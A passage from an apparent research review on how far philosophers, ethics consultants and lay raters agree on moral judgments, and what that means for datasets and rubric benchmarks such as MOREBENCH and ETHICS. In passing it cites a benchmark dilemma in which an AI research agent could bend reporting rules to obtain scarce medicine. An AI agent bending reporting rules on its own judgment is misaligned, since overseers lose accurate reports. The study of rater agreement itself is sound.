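The order also changed whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When switching came first, 24 percent rated pushing and switching the same. When pushing came first, 45 percent did. Philosophers were about as susceptible as other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26 percent to 56 percent, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 percent among other philosophers. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to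 chance, but it gives no evidence that specialising in ethics makes people less susceptible to the order of the cases.

A second test varied the wording. In a problem adapted from Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half the participants read how many people "will be saved" and the other half how many "will die", but the outcomes were the same. A similar problem described a nuclear accident. Among philosophers who saw the problem for the first time, 32 percent chose the gamble when they read about people saved and 79 percent when they read about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

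The versions were assigned at random, so at least 47 percent of the philosophers would presumably have answered differently if they had received the other one. Two philosophers who both read about deaths would agree 67 percent of the time, and two who both read about people saved would agree 56 percent of the time. Two who read different versions would agree only 40 percent of the time, which is less than the 50 percent expected if both answered at random.

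To try to eliminate these effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before each answer. These participants took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases but were just as susceptible to the effects. So were philosophers who said they already knew the problems, claimed expertise in them, or reported having a stable opinion beforehand. Very few people claimed both expertise and a stable opinion, so the result for that group is only suggestive.

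The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. If they do, the two versions describe different prospects, and it is reasonable to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered just as much when participants reached a second problem with the opposite wording. It mattered less, with 60 percent choosing the gamble in the "die" version and 56 percent in the "saved" version. Perhaps some participants had noticed the similarity and stuck with their first answer.

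Other results suggest that the order of cases can also affect whether philosophers endorse general principles, though less predictably. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46 percent after seeing them in another. In the newer study the shares were 59 and 62 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

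These experiments don't measure self-consistency as Hodgson did by pouring the same wine three times, because nobody judged the same case twice. The researchers also deliberately picked problems on which order and wording are known to sway ordinary people, so the results don't suggest that a philosopher's view of capital punishment would reverse if the question came after one about abortion. Ratings of the switch case may also shift easily because they are so close to neutral.

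The experiments reveal a source of error that ordinary agreement figures don't detect. If a dataset presents each case in only one wording and order, these bias every rater in the same direction. The raters' labels will then agree, and adding more raters won't correct the error. Developers can detect this bias by varying the wording and order of cases across raters.

### Clinical ethicists and identical cases

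Trolley cases are artificial, and there is little evidence about how often ethicists agree on the decisions they help make at work. The main study dates from 1993, and *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up to it. The original study surveyed 154 people at a meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, of whom 77 percent responded. Most respondents worked as ethics consultants or sat on ethics committees.

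Each of them read seven imaginary cases about a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no awareness. The cases differed in what the patient had asked for in an advance directive, a document written before the illness, and in what the family wanted. The respondents then said what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment.

The respondents broadly agreed on only one of the seven cases. In that case, both the directive and the family favoured stopping treatment, and 93 percent of respondents recommended stopping all of it, so two chosen at random would agree at least 86 percent of the time. Their recommendations on the other six varied considerably. They gave weight to the patient's wishes, but none followed the directive in every case. Their advice also depended on the family's wishes, legal constraints, the use of scarce resources and whether they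 would want such treatment themselves.

The influence of consultants' own wishes looks like the pattern noise that separates sentencing judges, since a consultant who would want to be kept alive will probably still want that next month. Most of the published guidelines were too equivocal to show which recommendations complied with them, so they offered little help. The consultants agreed on only one case, in which the two main considerations supported the same conclusion. Pathologists similarly agree more about invasive cancer than about atypia, although the consultants had difficulty weighing the facts rather than seeing them.

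Later work adds little. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2008), Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues gave one case about a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four wanted to help the people involved reach a consensus, but the American and Japanese experts differed in their assessments and recommendations. Four people are too few to estimate a rate of agreement.

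Better figures on agreement among clinical ethicists may be scarce because many consultants don't give verdicts that researchers could compare. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018) points out that the field has not agreed on whether consultants should make recommendations at all. Many see their job as helping a family and a medical team to talk.

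Ethics consultants also rely on different texts from one another. Kusterbeck, writing in the trade press, describes a survey in which 95 ethics consultants and educators named 451 different references they used. Pathologists and federal judges work from a much more uniform set of texts, which may make their judgments more alike whether or not the texts are right.

Experts also sometimes disagree about which consultants do good work. Bioethics Today's *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* discusses a pilot scheme in which reviewers graded portfolios of consultants' cases. Reliability was only 43 percent on a four-point scale and 74 percent when reviewers passed or failed each portfolio. Reviewers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs became more consistent with more training, so some of the disagreement probably came from unfamiliarity with the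 grading scheme, which is easier to fix than a difference in values.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

Philosophers who disagree about the footbridge case can still agree that an answer is bad if it ignores the man on the bridge. *MOREBENCH* relies on this kind of agreement. About two-thirds of the 53 experts who wrote its criteria for judging answers held doctorates. In 59 percent of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI must decide for itself, for example when a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

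The experts sorted their criteria into five groups. The largest, with 39 percent of the criteria, covers whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations. Another 24 percent cover whether it explains how those considerations relate to one another, and 13 percent whether the reasoning is clear. Only the remaining quarter concern the outcome, meaning whether the advice is helpful and harmless. An answer can therefore score well whichever course of action it recommends.

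Two experts independently graded the same answers to 100 dilemmas, deciding whether each answer met each of its criteria. Each expert made 7,176 of these decisions, and their agreement gave the kappa of 0.75 mentioned earlier. If they marked 50 to 70 percent of the criteria as met, which is plausible for these models, a kappa of 0.75 means they agreed on 88 to 90 percent of the decisions. That is well above the 60 to 76 percent for philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases, abortion and capital punishment.

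The two figures are for different tasks, however. Checking whether an answer mentions the friend's feelings is largely a matter of reading. Two graders can agree that it doesn't and still disagree about whether it should have, or whether the omission deserves a penalty of one point or three.

The finding that good arguments for opposite conclusions scored about the same is also weaker than it first appears. A language model, not a person, scored the arguments against the rubrics. And the design could not detect the most likely kind of bias, in which each rubric favours its own author's verdict. Six experts argued for a randomly chosen conclusion in each of the 30 cases, five others argued for the opposite conclusion, and the researchers compared the two groups' average scores. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the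 time, so the averages would be nearly equal even if every rubric were biased. To find such a bias, the researchers would have to ask each rubric's author for a verdict and check whether arguments for that verdict scored higher.

The rubrics do distinguish good reasoning from bad. The first group of experts also wrote deliberately mediocre and poor arguments, and the three grades of argument received significantly different scores. To handle disagreements between moral theories, the researchers had experts write criteria for 150 further examples strictly from within one theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. An expert can do this without accepting the theory, much as a lawyer can say what a statute requires while thinking it a bad law.

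### Did the experts choose the right criteria?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that models had scored poorly on *MOREBENCH* partly because of how the experts had written the rubrics. The experts' instructions said that each criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had the language model GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the changes. They rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44 percent.

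Some criteria combined several demands, such as that a solution be "suitable and humane". Others required an answer to raise a consideration and explain how it affected the whole argument. After the rewrite, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

The 44 percent is an estimate by GPT-5.4, which Zhu and Lazar chose because it was the strictest of three models they compared. The rise in scores is weaker evidence than it seems, since any test gets easier when its demands become more general. The rewritten test also separates the models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones, or a response can score well on the rewritten criteria by doing little more than mentioning the obvious points.

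But the finding does show a limitation of the 0.75 kappa. Two graders can easily agree that an answer fails a criterion that only one school of thought would consider essential, so kappa can be high even where the experts' own views have entered the rubric. If even half of the flagged criteria really are too narrow, more than a fifth of the benchmark rewards a particular way of arguing.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what the experts' rubrics contained, and those of much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent. So most of what an expert thinks worth checking can apparently be learned from text on the internet.

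They then counted the considerations that only one side had listed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, 5,748 appeared only in the model's rubric and 2,542 only in the expert's, or about five per model rubric and about two per expert rubric. Zhu and Lazar had picked dilemmas in which the experts seemed to have contributed the most points of their own, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the experts.

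The kinds of consideration matter more than the totals:

| Type of consideration | Only in the expert's rubric | Only in a model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's view | 285 | 829 |

The first three rows contain what most people would call moral considerations, and the totals there are close, at 1,330 for the experts and 1,448 for the models. About 80 percent of the models' surplus comes from the last two rows, which include advice to frame the dilemma fairly, separate facts from assumptions and suggest workable steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as substantive moral content. Still, the models raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the experts had not,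 while the experts raised it 23 times where the models had not. A philosopher who writes roughly 20 criteria for a case will leave some things out, and another philosopher would presumably leave out different things.

Models do less well when they have to find the morally relevant facts themselves. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, wrote new scenarios that buried these facts among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at picking them out. The same models had generally matched or beaten non-experts on published scenarios, where an author had already selected the relevant facts. Human agreement on such scenarios may not carry over to real cases either. Everyone who answers the footbridge question accepts that pushing the man will save the others and that nothing else will, but two ethicists in a hospital may disagree about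 the facts of the case, or about which facts matter, before they get to any disagreement about principles.

Neither *MOREBENCH* nor Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis measured how closely two experts agree about what belongs in a rubric. In *MOREBENCH*, the second expert edited the first one's draft, which hides any disagreement the editor didn't raise. The reanalysis compared experts with models. An experiment that measured agreement between experts would be fairly easy to run. Two philosophers who disagree about a dilemma could each write a rubric for it without seeing the other's, and researchers would then count the shared criteria and check whether the same answers score well on both.

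## How much do ordinary people agree when they label moral cases?

Researchers collect most moral labels from paid online workers, students and forum users, not from philosophers. Two studies from 2026 measured how often small groups of raters agree about everyday moral cases, and their results differed widely.

### Two sets of everyday cases

Machidon and Centa Strahovnik took 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Depending on the part, they decided whether an action was wrong, whether an excuse or a claim to deserve something was reasonable, which of two situations was better, or whether a person had shown a certain character trait. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 88.1 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.755.

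In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three raters judge 100 dilemmas adapted from DailyDilemmas, a collection of moral problems from daily life. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and must either report it or stay silent. The raters chose the better action twice, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading about a bad consequence of each option. They also said which option would be better for the person described, in this case the bully, regardless of whether it was morally right.

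| | ETHICS cases, verdict | DailyDilemmas, better action | DailyDilemmas, better for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Pairwise agreement | 88% | 65–69% | 94–98% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.755 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.92 |
| Cases on which all three raters agreed | 82% | 49–52% | 94% |

The last row follows from the pairwise agreement, because three raters with two options either all agree or split two to one.

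The three raters in the second study agreed on the better action only two-thirds of the time, but they agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit, so they had evidently read and understood the dilemmas. They disagreed about what the teacher should do at about the same rate as philosophers disagree about the trolley and footbridge cases.

Not knowing the consequences doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. After the raters read what could go wrong with each option, their average agreement rose only from 66 to 68 percent. In HealthBench, by contrast, missing information doubled the odds of a dispute. The comparison is imperfect because the raters who read about the consequences had already answered once and may have stuck to their first choice.

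The gap between the two studies is most likely due to the choice of cases. Each option in the DailyDilemmas items has a drawback, and Shafiei and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the moral ambiguity of many items. The ETHICS cases came from a dataset whose makers had tried to remove ambiguity. Differences between the raters may also have contributed, since one study had only five, who shared a broadly Central European background, and the other had only three.

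### How ETHICS dealt with disagreement

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which tests whether models can predict moral judgments that most people share. They therefore left out dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They asked online workers to describe one action that was clearly wrong and another that was not. The dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

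They then had other workers label the cases again and discarded those on which the workers disagreed. The rule varied:

| Part of ETHICS | Who labelled the cases again | Rule for keeping a case |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties and short everyday cases | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Character traits | 3 workers | All 3 agree |
| Ranking situations by pleasantness | 7 workers | A majority agrees with every comparison |
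| Long everyday cases | Users of an online forum, at least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes for the same verdict |

An agreement figure from ETHICS therefore describes cases that people had already agreed about. For the long cases, the rule practically guarantees high agreement, because if 95 percent of voters give one verdict, two voters chosen at random agree at least 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

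The four-out-of-five rule has a weaker effect, but it can still raise measured agreement considerably. Suppose that 95 percent of people give the same answer on half of the cases workers write, and that people split evenly on the other half. Two people would agree on about 70 percent of all the cases. Nearly all the clear cases would pass the rule, but so would 37.5 percent of the divisive ones, because at least four of five people from an evenly split population will often agree by chance. Two new people would agree on 79 percent of the cases that pass, and the nine-point rise would come entirely from which cases were kept.

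The raters in the 2026 study still disagreed about one verdict in eight. One reason may be that some divisive cases passed by luck. Another may be that Machidon and Centa Strahovnik also filtered the cases, which probably made them harder. They thought many ETHICS items could be answered from factual plausibility or wording alone, so they kept only those that seemed to require a moral judgment. Because the 88 percent agreement is the result of both filters, it doesn't measure how often people would agree about the moral questions they meet in a typical week.

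*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, also excludes examples with split evaluations. Excluding them is a sensible way to get clean labels for training, but a model trained only on the remaining cases gets no examples of questions on which people are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues did collect about 1,000 forum posts with nearly even votes, which they published separately without labels and used to test whether models could tell disputed cases from clear ones. The models of 2020 did poorly on this test.

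The filtering also affects comparisons between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues took their original labels from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, then had ten workers in India judge each of the short everyday cases in the test set. The Indian majority matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only cases on which the first group had already agreed. Comparing majorities also hides disagreement within each group, since the two majorities would match even if only 60 percent of Americans and 60 percent of Indians called an action wrong.

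### The same forum without the filter

The long ETHICS cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used the same forum but also kept the stories that divided its users. It includes 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight per story.

| Verdict | Share of all verdicts |
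|---|---|
| The author is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| The other person is in the wrong | 54.4% |
| Everybody is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

These shares, from a sample of the stories, don't show how much people disagree about any one story. For example, all seven people who judged a story about a man closing his door on a salesperson blamed the salesperson. Lourie and colleagues also estimated how well a predictor could do if it knew exactly how opinion was divided on each story. Their estimate implies that two people judging the same story agree roughly 57 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for verdicts on two different stories. That is a kappa of a little under 0.3, close to the DailyDilemmas result. The calculation is rough because it relies on their statistical model of how opinion varies between stories.

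So two people agree at least 90 percent of the time in one dataset and less than 60 percent of the time in another, though both datasets come from the same forum. The filter explains only part of the difference. *Scruples* has five possible verdicts where ETHICS has two, and people agree less often when they have more options. Hendrycks and colleagues also counted the upvotes on each comment as votes, while Lourie and colleagues counted only people who wrote their own verdict.

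Neither dataset shows how often people agree about moral questions in general. People presumably post on the forum when somebody has objected to what they did, so the stories are more contentious than most of daily life. But users can read earlier comments before they reply, and some may just agree with them. Lourie and colleagues give no breakdown by country, so their data can't show how much of the disagreement is cultural.

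The researchers also looked for a pattern in disagreements about simpler cases. They randomly paired short descriptions of actions from the forum and asked online workers which was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the first was worse. The researchers then collected answers to 20 of these pairs from 1,000 more people and found that a few underlying traits, such as caring more about harm or more about fairness, explained very little of the variation in their choices.

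If a few broad moral outlooks had caused most of the disagreement, the analysis should have revealed them, as philosophers' PhilPapers answers on the trolley and footbridge cases did. But Lourie and colleagues point out that randomly paired actions are often unrelated and that often neither is clearly worse. People may have been choosing almost arbitrarily. The result is therefore weak evidence about disputes in which people care about the answer.

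### People agree less on reasons than on verdicts

All but one of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested models' verdicts, and fewer than half also asked for a justification. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik asked both people and models for reasons. When raters judged an everyday action wrong, they picked one or more principles from a list of ten that included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, gratitude and respect. For excuses, they said whether the excuse was irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, or whether it showed that the duty was impossible to fulfil. In some cases they then picked principles too. For claims about what people deserve or how others should treat them, they chose a single reason.

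The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how much two raters' chosen principles overlap. The index is the number of principles both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one rater picks harm and truthfulness and another picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the index is 0.33.

| Reason given | Measure | Two human raters | A human and a model | Two leading models |
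|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind verdicts on excuses | Jaccard | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is right or wrong with an excuse | Pairwise agreement | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Reason for a verdict on justice | Pairwise agreement | 73% | 65% | 76% |

The 0.42 isn't directly comparable with the 88 percent agreement on verdicts, because choosing from ten principles gives people many more ways to differ than choosing between two verdicts, and the Jaccard index counts partly overlapping choices as only partial agreement. The single-choice questions in the last two rows are a closer comparison. People agreed on those 63 and 73 percent of the time, still well below 88 percent.

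Part of the remaining gap comes from the number of options, which kappa can correct for. On the justice cases, raters chose "deserved" 52 percent of the time and "not deserved" 37 percent, so they would agree on about 41 percent of cases by chance. That gives a kappa a little over 0.5, compared with 0.755 for verdicts across the whole dataset. Justice cases may also be harder than the others, which would lower agreement on the reasons for them. Even so, people seem to agree less about why something is wrong than about whether it is.

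But raters who give different reasons don't always disagree. A lie can be harmful, disrespectful and a breach of trust at once, so one rater may tick "harm" and another "truthfulness" although each would accept the other's reason. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two compatible readings from a dataset of political arguments. One person linked the claim that a multi-party system brings in fresh ideas to equal opportunity for everyone, while another linked it to achievement and personal security.

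Low overlap between raters' reasons may therefore reflect what came to mind first rather than disagreement. The high agreement between graders in *MOREBENCH* suggests that it is easier to agree on whether somebody has given a reason than to come up with the same one. To test whether raters actually disagree, researchers could show each rater the reasons the others chose and ask which ones they reject.

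### Models match the majority and give different reasons

Three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the ETHICS cases. The published agreement figures imply that a fourth person similar to the three raters would have matched their majority 88 to 93 percent of the time. The models therefore predicted the majority about as well as another person would, or slightly worse.

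The published kappas make the models look better than this, at 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.755 for the human raters. But the researchers appear to have calculated the two differently. The human figures imply chance agreement of about 51 percent, which is normal for questions with two answers, while the models' figures imply only 22 percent. One likely reason is that the researchers pooled labels from different kinds of question, which makes chance agreement look rarer. With the same chance agreement as the human raters, the models' kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77.

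Models and people differed most clearly in their reasons for rejecting excuses. Human raters most often called the excuse irrelevant (38 percent), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. In one case, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect whether you owe the toll, but every model called it morally wrong. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did in these cases.

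In the previous section's table, a person and a model overlapped less in their reasons than two people did, but the gap was modest, at 0.35 against 0.42 for everyday wrongs. The human-model figures also include four smaller open models, so the leading models may have overlapped with people more than that. The leading models stand out more for how closely they agreed with one another, at 0.69. A developer who used several of them as independent judges would get less variety of reasons than from the same number of people.

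Sometimes the different reasons led to different verdicts. In one case, a truck seller says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, apparently as a fair return for good service. The leading models did not, and Machidon and Centa Strahovnik suggest that many of the models applied a standard closer to formal entitlement.

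### Do trained raters agree more than beginners?

If raters disagree because they understand the task differently, training should help. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from a related task in *The Moralization Corpus*. They collected German texts, such as parliamentary debates and letters to newspapers, and had people mark passages that moralize, which means appealing to moral values to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" moralizes, but a neutral report about research on child poverty does not.

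Five people used the same detailed instructions to judge whether each of 150 passages was moralizing. Three were researchers who had worked on the project for more than a year, and two were student assistants with a few months' experience. The researchers agreed with one another more than the students did. They also marked more passages, 38 percent on average, while the students marked 23 and 24 percent. Since the students marked almost the same number, they disagreed mostly about which passages were moralizing.

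Becker and colleagues think the three researchers marked more passages because the project's definition of moralizing is broader than the everyday one, and they had learned from experience to apply it. One led the project and the other two were doctoral researchers on it, so their agreement may show only that they had learned the same definition. With five people, individual differences could also explain much of the result.

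The task was to recognise moralizing language, not to decide whether eating meat is wrong, and training may improve agreement less on moral questions like that. A supervisor can correct a student who has misread the definition of moralizing. But a supervisor who corrects a rater for thinking the teacher should protect her friend is telling the rater which moral view to hold. The raters might then agree more, but their labels would reflect the supervisor's opinion.

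Even with detailed instructions, at least four of the five people agreed on only about 79 percent of the passages. The rule that Hendrycks and colleagues used for most of ETHICS would have removed about a fifth of the passages, and measuring agreement on the rest would have made the task look easier than it was.

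## Is ethics an outlier once the measures and the cases are matched?

Moral judgments have some of the lowest and some of the highest agreement figures in the fields covered so far. The table summarizes the main results. Its last column gives a kappa, or a correlation where raters gave scores. "Est." marks figures that the researchers did not report and that were calculated from published totals.

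| Judgment | Raters | How researchers chose the cases | Pairwise agreement | Kappa or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsy, four categories | 3 expert pathologists | Extra atypia and DCIS | 75–83% | 0.65–0.77 (est.) |
| PTSD, Houston site | Pairs of clinicians | Included patients with several disorders | 85% | 0.69 |
| Major depression, Houston site | Pairs of clinicians | Included patients with several disorders | 65% | 0.25 |
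| AI health answers, against criteria | 186 physicians | Difficult conversations | 78% | 0.37 (est.) |
| Prison or no prison | 50 federal judges | Typical files | 68–78% | 0.3–0.55 (est.) |
| Length of prison term | 208 federal judges | Facts set at extremes | – | 0.46 (est.) |
| Wine scores | Experienced judges | Varied by study | – | 0.34 |
| Poems | 10 published poets | Quick student exercises | – | 0.3 (est.) |
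| Short stories | 10 published writers | Quick student exercises | – | 0.55 (est.) |
| Better-written passage | 28 writers | Human and AI imitations of famous authors | 77–84% | 0.41–0.67 |
| Six moral questions | Philosophers | Familiar and mostly disputed questions | 50–76% | 0.29 (est.) |
| AI answers to moral dilemmas, against criteria | 2 moral philosophy experts | Ambiguous dilemmas | 88–90% (est.) | 0.75 |
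| Everyday cases from ETHICS | 3 lay raters per case | Clear cases, with disputed ones removed | 88% | 0.755 |
| DailyDilemmas | 3 lay raters | A drawback to each option | 65–69% | 0.32–0.36 |
| Stories from *Scruples* | Forum users | Conflicts that people posted | 57% (est.) | Just under 0.3 (est.) |

The kappa for biopsies assumes that each pathologist used the four categories about as often as the panel did in its final diagnoses.

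### Why the raw ranking misleads

Much of the difference between rows in the last column comes from the design of the studies. In that column, philosophers appear to agree about ethics far less than pathologists agree about biopsies, and about as well as clinicians agree about depression.

The choice of statistic alone can change where a field ranks. The physicians who graded AI answers for HealthBench agreed 78 percent of the time. The same grades give a macro F1 of about 0.69, a kappa of about 0.37 and a Gwet's AC1 of about 0.66. The physicians' kappa is only about 0.08 higher than the philosophers' kappa of 0.29, a much smaller gap than the one that appears when the 78 percent is set beside that 0.29. The correlations for wine and literature are even harder to compare, because they don't reflect how generous each judge is overall.

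People also agree less often when they have more answers to choose from, as in both the Polish sentencing exam and the survey question about eating meat.

The choice of cases probably affects measured agreement the most. Philosophers designed the footbridge case to divide people, whereas ETHICS excludes cases that people disagreed about.

The biopsy study gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Agreement with the panel rose from 75 to 92 percent when the researchers reweighted the slides to match ordinary practice. Nobody can do the same for ethics yet, because nobody knows what share of moral questions is disputed, but the arithmetic is easy to try. Philosophers agreed 65 percent of the time, on average, on the six survey questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives examples of beliefs that nearly all ethicists share, such as that pain is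 bad and that parents should take care of their children. Suppose that philosophers agree 99 percent of the time on questions like these, and that only one moral question in ten is as contested as the six in the survey. Overall agreement would be

0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.956

or about 96 percent. If the uncontested questions were evenly split between right and wrong actions, kappa would be about 0.91 instead of 0.29. The one-in-ten share is invented, but kappa can rise this far without any philosopher changing an opinion.

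One remedy is to compare hard cases only with hard cases. Ethics then looks fairly ordinary. Philosophers agreed about the footbridge, and lay raters agreed about the DailyDilemmas, nearly as often as clinicians agreed about depression and judges agreed about prison. But this matching is partly circular. If we call a case hard because experts disagree about it, the hard cases in any two fields will show similar agreement. A better comparison would hold the task constant and let agreement vary.

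### Experts grading AI answers against written criteria

The most closely matched tasks are those that physicians did for HealthBench and moral philosophy experts did for *MOREBENCH*. Both groups decided whether a language model's answer met a written criterion. The ethics experts reached a kappa of 0.75. Neither OpenAI nor Borgohain and Mariathas reported a kappa for the physicians, but their published totals are enough to estimate one.

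Two physicians agreed on about 78 percent of grades, and 77 percent of all grades were "met". If two physicians each said "met" 77 percent of the time at random, they would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 percent. So

kappa = (0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.37

or 0.38 without the rounding.

A rough check against the published macro F1 scores suggests that an overall kappa of 0.37 is plausible. When two graders say "met" equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation, which corresponds to kappas between 0.14 and 0.46. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite MedHELM, another set of medical tests, in which clinicians rating models' answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.43. Kappa behaves much like an intraclass correlation, so this result is also close to 0.37.

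Kappa may understate how much the physicians agreed, because they marked most criteria as met. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, reports AC1 beside kappa for this reason, and the table gives both. The estimates for the ethics experts again assume that they marked 50 to 70 percent of the criteria as met.

| | Physicians, HealthBench | Ethics experts, *MOREBENCH* |
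|---|---|---|
| Graders | 186 | 2 |
| Criteria | 34 general ones | At least 20 written for each dilemma |
| Pairwise agreement | 78% | 88–90% (est.) |
| Kappa | 0.37 (est.) | 0.75 |
| AC1 | 0.66 (est.) | 0.75–0.82 (est.) |
| GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the experts | 0.71 | At least 0.76 |

The ethics experts agreed more on every measure, but by much less on AC1 than on kappa. These results don't show that ethicists agree about ethics more than physicians agree about medicine.

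One reason for caution is that the *MOREBENCH* criteria may be easier to check. *MOREBENCH* told its criterion writers to make each criterion objective, specific to the dilemma and limited to a single point. A physician applying a general criterion, such as whether an answer recommends urgent care in an emergency, may first have to decide whether the situation is an emergency. The last row of the table suggests that this difference matters. GPT-4.1 graded both sets of answers and matched the experts better on ethics, as we would expect if the ethics criteria are easier to check. (Its *MOREBENCH* figure is the lowest of five, three for the answering models and two for the kinds of dilemma.) But the ethics experts' lead over the physicians is larger than GPT-4.1's improvement from medicine to ethics, so easier criteria may not be the whole explanation.

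The number of graders is another reason. The *MOREBENCH* figure measures agreement between two particular people, and another pair might have read the instructions differently. The HealthBench figure is an average over many pairs of physicians, so a few unusual pairs hardly affect it.

The answers may also have differed in how hard they were to grade. Physicians agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas warn that this pattern is partly automatic, because they measured an answer's quality by the same grades they used to measure agreement, but a weaker version remained when they left out the grade they were trying to predict. If fewer of the *MOREBENCH* answers were borderline, it was easier for the ethics experts to agree.

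A better experiment would have several physicians and several philosophers grade answers against criteria written under the same instructions. Until somebody runs it, the comparison supports only the conclusion that experts can apply written criteria to moral reasoning at least roughly as consistently as physicians apply them to medical answers. Applying written criteria is the task that matters for training with rubrics. The comparison doesn't show whether the experts would agree on what to do in the dilemma, or on which criteria to write.

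### Random and systematic disagreement by field

Two fields with the same kappa can still differ in whether their disagreement would average out. There is less evidence on this than on consensus, because few researchers showed the same person the same case twice.

| Field | Evidence of random disagreement | Evidence of systematic disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Atypia in breast biopsies | Pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time | Diagnoses leaned milder than the panel's |
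| AI health answers | Not measured | Hardly any physicians were consistently harsh or lenient |
| Sentencing | Not measured | Sentences varied with judges' aims, ideology and region |
| Wine | About half of the variation in scores | About a sixth, from stable personal taste |
| Prose | Not measured | Writers and general readers gave different reasons |
| Philosophers' verdicts | Order and wording changed the answers | Answers to the trolley and footbridge cases formed coherent outlooks |
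| Everyday moral cases | Broad moral traits barely predicted choices between unrelated actions | Little evidence either way |

Disagreement is most clearly random in wine judging and diagnoses of atypia, and most clearly systematic in sentencing and philosophers' verdicts. The disagreement in HealthBench could be either kind. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with themselves might account for 20 to 40 percent of the variation that their model left unexplained. But they base this estimate on the results for atypia, and reading a slide is very different from grading a chatbot's answer.

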